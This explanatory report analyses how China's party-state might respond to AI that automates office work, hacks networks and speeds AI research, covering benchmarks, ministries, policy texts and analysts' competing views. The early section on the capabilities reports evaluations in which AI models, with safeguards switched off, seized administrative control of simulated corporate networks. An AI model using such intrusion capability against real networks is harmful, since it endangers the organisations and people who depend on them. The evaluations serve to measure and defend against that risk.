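# How China's political system would respond to automated remote work, advanced AI hacking and automated AI research

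## The three capabilities and the institutions that would respond to them

China is a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party makes the main decisions and directs the ministries, provinces, courts and army. The term "party-state" refers to the Party and these institutions together. China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence as a source of growth and national strength for about a decade. Regulators also moved early to control it, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on chatbots and other generative AI in 2023.

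Three further developments would test that system more than chatbots have. AI could do most of the work that people now do on computers, break into well-defended networks, and carry out the research that produces better AI. Each of these capabilities already exists in part. Observers of Chinese politics disagree about what Beijing would do as they mature, and much of the disagreement is about which part of the party-state would prevail.

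### The capabilities and their state in late 2026

In automated remote work, AI does jobs that can be done entirely on a computer, at acceptable quality and at lower cost than a person. The most direct measure is Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test made of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the paper, the projects come from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and earned $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

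When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The best score since then is 15.8%, by Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the score as 16.1%. That figure came from an earlier count, when reviewers had evaluated only 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

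A sixfold rise in under a year is fast, but it is easy to read too much into the score. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is a large part of most office jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks in tests of this kind are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI had automated a whole profession. Newer models have not closed that gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Cost is also a problem. The testers gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 a project, which is not far below the median human fee, and a Chinese employer would have to compare a bill like that with Chinese wages.

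Advanced AI hacking means AI finding and exploiting software weaknesses, or running a network intrusion, with little human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. It reported that in spring 2026 the best model it had tested, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, completed a small, undefended range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

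The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the fictional firm's research systems. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the quickest run.

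The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. That is compatible with the institute's view that the result is a lower bound on what the models can do, since a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve on it. Since the spring, the best models have become able to break into a network that has no obvious hole, provided nobody is monitoring it.

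Automated AI research means AI systems doing the engineering and experiments that lead to better AI systems. If the improved systems then build their successors, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up.

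That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also found that people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

The companies' own figures deserve less weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. OpenAI offers more of a target than a measurement. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its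 own development?*

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those others presumably include Chinese laboratories. So unless their intelligence services know more, officials in Beijing are judging the most consequential of the three capabilities from the same limited public record as everyone else.

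These headline results all come from American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. The models that Chinese firms and agencies can readily use are mostly Chinese, and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed frontier models (the most capable of their time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautions that this comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps of 2026. Still, a planner in Beijing could plausibly assume that China will have something like today's American hacking capability within a year or so. No comparable estimate exists for research automation, because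 METR looked only at Anthropic.

### Who would decide

Formal authority in the Party is concentrated in a small group at the top. The Party congress of October 2022 elected a Central Committee of 205 full members, which meets about once a year. The Central Committee chose a Politburo of 24, including a seven-member Standing Committee led by Xi Jinping as general secretary. The Politburo meets roughly monthly, and the state news agency publishes short accounts of its meetings. Most Standing Committee meetings go unreported. The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an outside expert lectures the members and Xi then speaks. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, an engineer from Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI.

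The central Party commissions rank below the Politburo. Each brings together the heads of the ministries and Party departments with a stake in its subject. In 2018 the Party turned several of its informal "leading small groups" into permanent commissions with their own offices. Four commissions matter most here. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission handles the internet and much of AI regulation, the Central National Security Commission handles threats to the regime and the country, and the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission handles the economy. Xi leads these three. The Party added the fourth, the Central Science and Technology Commission, in 2023 to steer research, and the science ministry now does its staff work.

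The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, runs the government day to day. It once had considerable autonomy in economic policy, but this has shrunk under Xi, and a 2024 revision of the law on the State Council codified the Party's leadership over it.

A new problem usually moves up through this structure before leaders make a decision. A ministry, a state think tank or an intelligence service sends up an internal report. A senior leader writes a comment in the margin, which officials treat as an order to look into the matter. A commission's office or a vice-premier then gathers the ministries to bargain over a draft, and the Politburo or its Standing Committee approves the important decisions. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described this bargaining in *Policy Making in China* (1988), and it became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Xi's commissions were meant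 to reduce the fragmentation, and they have probably succeeded on the limited number of subjects that he follows closely.

Ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders, and a province has the same rank as a ministry. This matters because different institutions would handle the three capabilities.

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security would be the first to deal with job losses. It runs employment policy, labour arbitration and unemployment insurance, and is responsible for annual goals such as the 12 million new urban jobs that the government promised for 2025, but it is not a strong ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and approves large investments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturers, telecoms and the software industry. Both are responsible for growth and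 industrial upgrading, so they would initially regard office automation as a success.

The Cyberspace Administration of China writes most of the rules for AI services. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so the same staff work under a Party name and a government name. This gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator of its size. Its original job is to control online information, so its officials tend to start by asking what information a new AI model might give the public. The agency has much less experience with the questions raised by a model that could help run a research laboratory.

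An AI model that can break into networks is both a tool and a danger for the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army's Cyberspace Force. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, catches spies at home and collects intelligence abroad. American prosecutors have charged its officers and contractors with hacking foreign companies and governments, which Beijing denies. The Cyberspace Force, formed as a separate force in 2024, answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the State Council. For the Ministry of Public Security, the police, such a model is mainly a danger, because the ministry supervises the protection of critical information infrastructure, the legal category for networks such as power, finance and telecoms whose failure would harm national security or daily life.

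The Ministry of Commerce gets involved in disputes with other countries. It administers export controls and a blacklist of foreign companies, and in April 2025 it helped impose licensing requirements on exports of seven rare earth metals in response to American tariffs. If the United States further restricted China's access to chips or models, the ministry would probably make the first visible response.

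No single ministry is in charge of automated AI research. The science ministry, the state planners, the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the security services could each claim a part of it. When that many bodies have a claim to an issue, it goes up to a commission or to Xi himself, or the decision is delayed.

### What a policy text binds anyone to do

Because the deliberations are secret, outside analysts work largely from published texts. These texts differ greatly in force, and the common mistake is to treat a speech, a regulation and a city's action plan as equal evidence of "China's policy".

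| Text | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or article by a top leader, often in the Party journal *Qiushi* | The general secretary or another senior leader | No legal force; Party members must study it and officials align their plans with it |
| Central Committee decision | The Central Committee | Binds Party members through Party discipline; sets the agenda for years |
| Five-year plan | The legislature, on the Party's proposal | Some targets are binding on governments, others only "anticipated" |
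| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; courts apply it |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Binds everyone; courts apply it |
| Opinion | The State Council, sometimes jointly with the Party centre | Binds lower governments through the chain of command; sets no penalties for firms |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries, or the Cyberspace Administration | Binds the firms and people it covers; can carry only modest penalties of its own |
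| Local plan | A province or city | Commits that government's departments and money, usually for a few years |

In China, a statement's political weight can differ from its legal force. A speech by Xi does not legally bind companies, but it can redirect more money than any ministry rule because every official who reads it knows that superiors have read it too. Regulators can enforce a ministry rule immediately, even if no Politburo member has thought about its subject. When the two conflict, the speech usually prevails, but this can take a year or more, and firms must comply with the rule in the meantime.

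Under the Legislation Law, a ministry rule may not add to the duties of citizens or companies unless a law or a State Council decision gives it a basis. Courts hearing cases against the government must apply laws and regulations but only "refer to" ministry rules. A labour ministry that wanted to forbid some kind of automation would therefore need the backing of the State Council or the legislature, and to get it the ministry would first have to persuade the planners.

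Opinions are the type of policy document most often misread abroad, because the word sounds like advice. A provincial governor treats them as an instruction. They leave open how to reach the goal and who pays, but are usually followed by a division of tasks among departments and a date for reporting back. The State Council issued its AI+ initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy, as opinions in August 2025, about 17 months after the premier introduced the phrase in his annual report to the legislature. Local plans followed.

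China's five-year plans distinguish "anticipated" targets from binding ones. Missing an anticipated target is embarrassing for officials, but missing a binding one can damage their careers. In the plan for 2021 to 2025, the targets for unemployment and economic growth were anticipated, while those for grain output and carbon emissions were binding.

### Why local governments and firms pick and choose

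Provinces, cities and counties do most of the Chinese state's work and account for about 85% of public spending. So the effect of any central decision about AI and jobs would depend on several thousand local leaders, who have reasons to carry out some parts of it and neglect others.

The first institution is the promotion system, in which the Party committee at each level appoints the leaders one level down and grades them against lists of targets. A few are "veto" targets, where one failure, such as a large protest or a deadly industrial accident, can cancel out good marks elsewhere. *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, 1999) found that village and township cadres enforced unpopular measures such as birth limits and fee collection while ignoring popular ones. It attributed this to the grading, because superiors could count births and money but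 could not easily measure fair treatment.

Researchers disagree about how much economic growth helps an official's career. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), found that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), found no such reward among Central Committee members, whose rank was better explained by factional ties, education and the revenue their provinces collected. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), partly reconcile these findings, since in their data performance counts for more at lower levels of government than at the top. If that is right, the county and city officials who would deal directly with an automating employer have the strongest career reason to pursue growth.

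AI lends itself to number-chasing because a city can count data centres, pilot projects and firms that say they use AI. It is harder to count clerks who return to their home provinces when their contracts aren't renewed, since they appear, if at all, in another government's statistics. Xi has complained about the resulting herd behaviour. In July 2025 he asked a central conference on cities whether every province really had to build industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

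Tax revenue gives local governments a similar incentive, up to a point. They keep half of value-added tax and 40% of corporate income tax, so a firm that becomes more profitable by cutting staff can bring in more revenue for the city. But employers also pay pension and unemployment contributions for each worker, so layoffs reduce those contributions while claims rise. A mayor with three years left in the post may well care more about the tax revenue, though the officials who run the insurance funds will notice the lost contributions and higher claims.

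Debt and falling land income also limit what cities can do. Cities used to pay for a great deal by selling land-use rights, but income from those sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 5 trillion in 2024. The finance ministry put local governments' hidden debt, the borrowing they had kept off their official books, at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, and Beijing has since let them swap much of it for ordinary bonds. Cities in this position have little to spend on retraining or wage subsidies unless the central government sends the money. They also badly want investment, so they will not press firms that offer it much about headcount.

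Localities still comply when the centre makes something a veto target and sends inspectors, and they often go further than required. The prospect of unrest can also move them to act. A city that has let a big employer automate quietly for years may press it to rehire workers once a few hundred of them gather outside the government offices. Officials are keen to avoid such protests in the run-up to a Party congress, and the next one is due in autumn 2027.

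State-owned and private firms are likely to respond differently. The Party appoints the heads of the large state-owned companies, and the government asks those companies to hire more graduates when the job market is weak. They are therefore likely to adopt AI visibly but cut staff slowly, more through retirement than layoffs. Private firms face harder competition and have thinner margins, so they have good reason to claim the subsidy for adopting AI and describe the resulting layoffs as something else.

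Analysts of these institutions and incentives have four different expectations of Beijing. The first is that it would put jobs and public order first, and would slow or cushion automation wherever it threatened either. The second is that it wants AI widely used in factories, offices and public services, and has little interest in racing to build a general intelligence that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The third is that it would mobilise chips, money and people to match or overtake the United States if it saw proof that AI could automate hacking or research. The fourth is that the Party would accept limits on the most advanced AI, possibly by agreement with Washington, because it fears losing control of AI systems or of the country.

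## The view that jobs and public order come first

China wants AI in most of its economy by 2030, and it also wants people to keep their jobs. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, argues that the second aim will increasingly hold back the first. She studies technology policy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and is answering a common American assumption that China can automate without political resistance. With some steps filled in that she leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows:

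1. The Party justifies its rule partly by providing jobs and rising incomes.
2. AI threatens white-collar jobs in particular, and the people who hold or want those jobs are mostly educated, well-connected city dwellers.
3. The welfare system would replace little of their lost income.
4. Unrest damages officials' careers, so they would try to head it off.
5. When stability and productivity collide, the leadership chooses stability.

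If all five hold, Beijing would slow automation once it threatened mass white-collar unemployment. The first four are fairly well supported, and most of the dispute is about the fifth.

### Jobs, graduates and the Party's claim to rule

Scanlon describes a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in exchange for better living standards. Chinese officials say something similar. In November 2025 the Party newspaper *Study Times* ran an article that tied employment directly to social stability and long-term governance, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Gong Piming, who wrote the article, works at a think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission. His emphasis on employment is telling because the commission's planners have more reason than most to welcome automation.

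The government has little room to spare in its main employment target. It wants urban unemployment at around 5.5% in 2026, and the rate in October was 5.1%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). About 470 million people work in towns and cities, so the gap is roughly two million people. Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI threatens about 70 million Chinese jobs, according to The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ*. If 3% of those jobs were lost and nobody found other work, unemployment would rise to about the target level.

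Many people who lost their jobs would find some other work. The statistics bureau counts anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week as employed, so an accountant who loses her job and starts delivering meals does not raise the unemployment rate. The Insider notes that the five-year employment plan of July 2026 had no numerical target for new urban jobs, for the first time in decades. The government may be retreating from its promise of jobs, or may just be reluctant to make a promise that AI might force it to break. The annual target of 12 million new urban jobs is still in place.

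Unemployment is far higher among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students. Scanlon cites 18.9% in August 2025 and 16.9% in March 2026, and calls this a modest fall. But those two months are a poor comparison, because the rate jumps every summer when graduates start looking for work. It fell to 14.9% in June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Youth Jobless Rate Falls Again in June, but Labor Pressures Persist* (2026). By August, Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) reports, it was back at 18.9%, equal to the highest rate since the bureau changed its method in 2023.

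China's youth unemployment rate was 17.2% in October 2026, the latest figure, according to UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). It was 17.3% in October 2025, according to The Star's *China’s jobless rate for young people eases to 16.9%* (2025). The rate is very high, but it barely changed in a year when AI improved a great deal.

Hiring data give a better idea of AI's effect on jobs. According to The Insider, Bloomberg studied about 10 million online job advertisements from July 2021 to June 2025. Vacancies halved overall, partly because the economy slowed, and fell by about ten percentage points more in the occupations most exposed to AI. The period starts 16 months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't account for the whole difference. One Chinese study estimates that AI cut hiring by 5.2% between 2023 and early 2026. If these estimates are roughly right, AI has worsened a job market that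 was weak for other reasons.

The fear is more widespread than the measured effect. About 12.7 million students graduated in 2026, a record, and their families gave up a lot for their degrees. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that Chinese households spend 17.1% of their annual income on education, which it calls the highest share in the world. In a 2025 survey by the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, 71.59% of young respondents said they worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That wording combines two worries, so we can't tell how many respondents were thinking of AI. Tencent's research institute asked more directly in September 2025, and nearly 80% of respondents feared that AI would devalue their professional skills.

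Informal polls look even worse. According to Il Foglio's *Beijing is staking everything on AI* (2026), 10,000 of the 14,000 people who answered a 2025 graduate's poll on the social media app Xiaohongshu said they were still out of work, though people without jobs had more reason to answer.

Policy experts have become worried about jobs too. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes small surveys in which he asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second two years later.

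The best-known Chinese economist on this side of the debate is Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He wrote in a recent book that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation", according to DealStreetAsia's *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*. The timing is hard to dispute, because a company can close a department in a month but new occupations take years to grow. The claim that losses outweigh gains is more contentious, and Geopolitechs reports that experts affiliated with the labour ministry think new jobs could match or exceed those lost. Even if they are right, a gap of several years between the losses and the gains would be a problem for a government worried about unrest.

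Cai's remedies support the argument less than his diagnosis does. Scanlon reports that in February 2026 he called for more social spending, a look at universal basic income, and subsidies for "Baumol jobs". These jobs, named after the economist William Baumol, are ones in which productivity barely rises, such as live performance. The measures would help people live with automation and would not require slowing it down.

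But little of that help exists now. Unemployment insurance pays less than the local minimum wage, whatever the person earned before, and stops after two years at most. It requires a year of contributions, so a graduate who has never had a job gets nothing. ChinaTalk adds that gig workers, the self-employed and rural residents fall outside much of the welfare system, and that Xi has attacked "welfarism" for encouraging laziness.

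In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) finds that many Chinese economists doubt the state has the money or institutions for broad retraining and better social security. One warns that reform could take ten to twenty years. Protecting existing jobs is therefore attractive to an indebted government, because employers pay for it.

### What makes officials respond

As evidence that officials listen, Scanlon reports that local governments in China answered 36% of queries in field experiments, compared with 22% in the United States. She credits researchers at UCLA and Hong Kong University, but the figures match those in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu, 2023), whose American author is at the University of Southern California. In 2017 and 2018, Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu wrote to the mayor's office in more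 than 6,000 cities, posing as someone who wanted to open a factory, and counted the replies they received within 90 days.

The result shows little about how officials respond to grievances, because none of the letter writers had one. German cities answered 37% of the letters, so the Chinese rate is not unusual. Chinese cities were also 9% more likely to answer when the proposed factory made construction materials than when it recycled waste, which Köhler and colleagues regard as consistent with pressure from above for economic growth. Officials who answer letters because of that pressure might well side with an employer that automates jobs.

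Scanlon would have found better support in Chen, Pan and Xu's *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They posted requests on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties asking how to get a cash benefit for people on very low incomes. About a third of the counties replied. A vague threat of collective action, or a threat to complain to higher authorities, raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no difference. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent more than 1,200 appeals to Chinese mayors' mailboxes. They found that the intensity of local social conflict was one of two main predictors of how well the service worked.

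Local officials do seem to respond to the threat of unrest, as one would expect when protests hurt their chances of promotion. But in these experiments they only gave information, which takes almost no effort. Telling a large taxpayer to keep staff it no longer needs is a much bigger concession.

A closer test came in Wuhan in mid-2024, when taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. According to Scanlon, after an uproar on social media the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and expansion to more cities for several months. An industry representative also told her that the delivery company Meituan had limited its autonomous vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers. The Meituan account rests on that one unnamed source, and both cases involve drivers, whose replacement is easy for the public to see.

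Growth seems to come first until protests start. In March 2026 Shujing He of the consultancy Plenum judged that adopting AI was a higher priority for Beijing than acting early against job losses, according to DealStreetAsia. The State Council's October guidelines urge caution in labour-intensive industries but still favour adoption. So far, the authorities have promoted automation until it caused visible trouble and then delayed it. This suggests that stability does not always take priority, though repeated delays could still slow automation considerably.

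### What the view predicts for the three capabilities

The view's clearest prediction is about automated remote work, but it has not been tested yet. The best AI still fails most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and China has not had mass white-collar layoffs that anyone can firmly attribute to AI. If such layoffs come, Beijing would probably keep the AI+ targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 while pressing employers to adopt AI without cutting staff, starting with big employers in big cities. State employers would need less pressing because they are already slow to cut staff. ChinaTalk cites estimates that about 50 million people are on some kind of government-funded payroll.

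The argument is weaker for graduates who never get a first job. People laid off together can protest together, but these graduates are scattered across the country and have nobody in particular to blame. If AI mostly reduces hiring, as the vacancy figures suggest, white-collar unemployment could rise a lot without the kind of protest that makes officials act.

Scanlon does not discuss advanced AI hacking, but the same priorities would lead Beijing to see it mainly as a threat to order at home. An attack that stopped mobile payments or hospital systems could anger more people in a day than layoffs would in a year. Beijing would probably keep tight control over who in China can use the most capable hacking models and put more pressure on banks and utilities to defend themselves. This view is compatible with the security services using such models abroad.

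This view is least useful for predicting the response to automated AI research. Laboratories employ few people, and those people can usually find other work, so automating their jobs would not cause mass protests. The effect on employment would come later, when other employers adopted the better models. A government that cared only about jobs and order would restrict how companies use AI without restricting the laboratories.

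### The ageing workforce

The most common objection is that China is running out of workers. According to DealStreetAsia, about 300 million people will retire in the next decade, an average of 30 million a year, which is more than twice the number of new graduates. People who make this objection, including Chinese policymakers, argue that AI would do work that nobody is left to do and that the extra output would help pay for pensions.

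That may well be right over twenty years, but the timing is bad. China's births began their steep fall after 2017, so the small cohorts will not reach the graduate job market until the late 2030s. Farquharson reports that openings for graduates are shrinking while the number of graduates keeps growing. The government has also been raising the retirement age since January 2025, which eases the pension problem but keeps older workers in their jobs longer.

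The jobs left open by retiring workers also differ from those that AI would replace. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, against 47% in the United States. A language model cannot do a retired welder's job, and an unemployed marketing graduate probably does not want it. Ageing gives Beijing good reason to welcome robots in factories and care homes, but much less reason to welcome software that replaces junior office staff. The October guidelines already make some allowance for this. They encourage AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, according to NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights*.

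### Repression instead of concessions

The Party could also allow automation and stop the unemployed from organising. All legal unions belong to a state-run federation, and when workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities cracked down and jailed people, according to ChinaTalk. Officials can also suppress bad news. The statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment in 2023 after it reached 21.3%, then resumed with students excluded, according to Milliyet. The Party survived the state-enterprise layoffs of the 1990s, which were far larger than any layoffs AI has caused so far.

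There may be little protest to repress. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that most white-collar workers respond to AI by trying to outdo their colleagues. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that repeated upheavals have taught Chinese society which responses to disruption are permissible. If these accounts are right, graduates could be miserable for years without alarming the leadership.

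But the county officials in the experiment by Chen and colleagues could also have used repression, and the threat of collective action still made them more helpful. Chinese authorities often arrest the organisers and give everyone else part of what they asked for.

Repression also doesn't raise consumer spending, which has lagged partly because people fear for their jobs, according to PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. Many of the economists in Farquharson's review fear a spiral in which lost jobs and lower wages weaken demand, and companies respond by replacing more staff. Such a spiral would give Beijing an economic reason to slow layoffs even if nobody protested. The government could instead give households more money and let automation continue, but Xi's dislike of welfare makes that harder.

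## The view that Beijing wants wide use of AI, not a race to general intelligence

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that China's leaders badly want AI in every workplace and care much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. He thinks they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such a technology brings benefits when factories, hospitals and offices use it, and a country can gain a great deal from it without being the first to develop it. A government that wanted AI used this widely might accept a lot of disruption to achieve it. If Chan is right, Beijing would treat automated office work, hacking and AI research as three more applications to promote and regulate, and would see no need for an emergency programme.

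### What the AI+ initiative asks for

The best evidence for this view is the AI+ initiative. The opinions from the State Council (2025) cover six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for scientific research; faster movement from discovery to product |
| Industry | AI in factory design and production; smart farm machinery; AI agents in software, finance, law and logistics |
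| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, digital assistants |
| Well-being | AI tutors, assisted diagnosis, elder care, agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers |
| Governance | City management, government paperwork, public security, disaster warning, management of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI; help for developing countries that want to build up their own |

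Eight further parts cover what these uses need, such as data, computing power and trained staff. Chan notes that the opinions do not directly mention AGI. They do call for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, and analysts who expect Beijing to race give that passage more weight.

In the usual English translation, the targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 are for the penetration rate of new "smart terminal devices" and AI agents. The devices include phones, cars and wearables, and agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The State Council's Chinese text is slightly broader, because it lists devices and agents only as examples of the applications that count. The targets don't measure the share of jobs done by AI or the share of companies using it. Someone who buys a phone with an AI assistant might therefore count towards them even if nothing changes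 at work.

It is also unclear whether the 70% is a share of people, households, firms or devices sold. *"AI+" Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes it as the adoption of AI applications in the six fields, but it is hard to see what 70% adoption in "global cooperation" would mean. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that Beijing gave no guidance on how to measure penetration. Local officials can probably choose a measure that makes them look good.

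The State Council addressed the opinions to every provincial government and ministry, and told the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate them. The council set no quotas for provinces or companies and no penalties for falling short, and it told each region to adapt the work to local conditions. The pressure comes from the deadline, and Huo Fupeng, head of a centre under the commission, called the next one to two years a "critical window", according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025).

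Ministries then wrote more concrete plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy and calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing. A ministry can meet these goals by selecting enterprises and models and counting them. An education plan followed in April 2026.

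China's main planning document, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, was published in March 2026 and includes AI+. It keeps the six fields and makes valuable applications the main driver of better models. But none of its 20 main indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which has a non-binding target of 12.5% in 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024.

### The case that Beijing isn't racing

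Chan starts from a puzzle. The heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI all the time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go past it and improve itself. Officials seldom mention it, and Chan suggests three reasons:

1. They are unsure how fast AI will progress and whether today's methods can reach AGI at all.
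2. They don't think the first country to get there would win everything. Chinese companies have often caught up quickly once someone else has proved that a technology works, as they did with electric cars.
3. They see AI as a tool that makes other industries more productive, much as they saw the internet when they launched an "Internet+" initiative in 2015.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a system built for one task. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and Chan points to a follow-up article in the *People's Daily* that explained it in roughly this second sense. But the article supports his reading less than he suggests, because the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and says that it can generalise as people do, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

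Private enthusiasm for AGI can be just as hard to interpret. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", an online guide whose community claims eight million members. Among hundreds of documents, many about making money from AI, she found two articles on AGI as a concept.

Leaders' speeches, like the AI+ opinions, emphasize applying AI. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), a short article for the American Enterprise Institute, examines the official summary of Xi's remarks at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. State television called for an "application-oriented" approach in its headline, and Xi talked about upgrading traditional industries, sharing data and training people. Rinehart adds that most delegates at the legislature's 2024 session saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. Official summaries are good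 evidence of what Xi wants officials to work on, but much weaker evidence of what he believes or worries about, because the Party decides what to leave out.

ChinaTalk set out the argument as a debate between an invented Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and an invented Skeptic, using evidence up to early 2025. The Skeptic's best points are about computing power and spending, which is harder to fake than stated aims. An AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 national plan spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later invited proposals on AGI, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and described computing centres with 1,024 chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years for AI, but the money was also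 meant for robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft.

The Believer replies that American export controls have left China short of chips, and that China would build the big clusters if it could. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, often underused centres. ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic won, especially on government policy, but warns that the evidence could change quickly.

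Chan doubts that Beijing is secretly racing to build general intelligence, partly because officials and state laboratories use the term AGI openly. He says that if Beijing were racing, it would import as many advanced American chips as it could get, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba to pool their computing power, and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of these. They are a useful test because each would have drawbacks for Beijing and be hard to hide.

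### What the view predicts for the three capabilities

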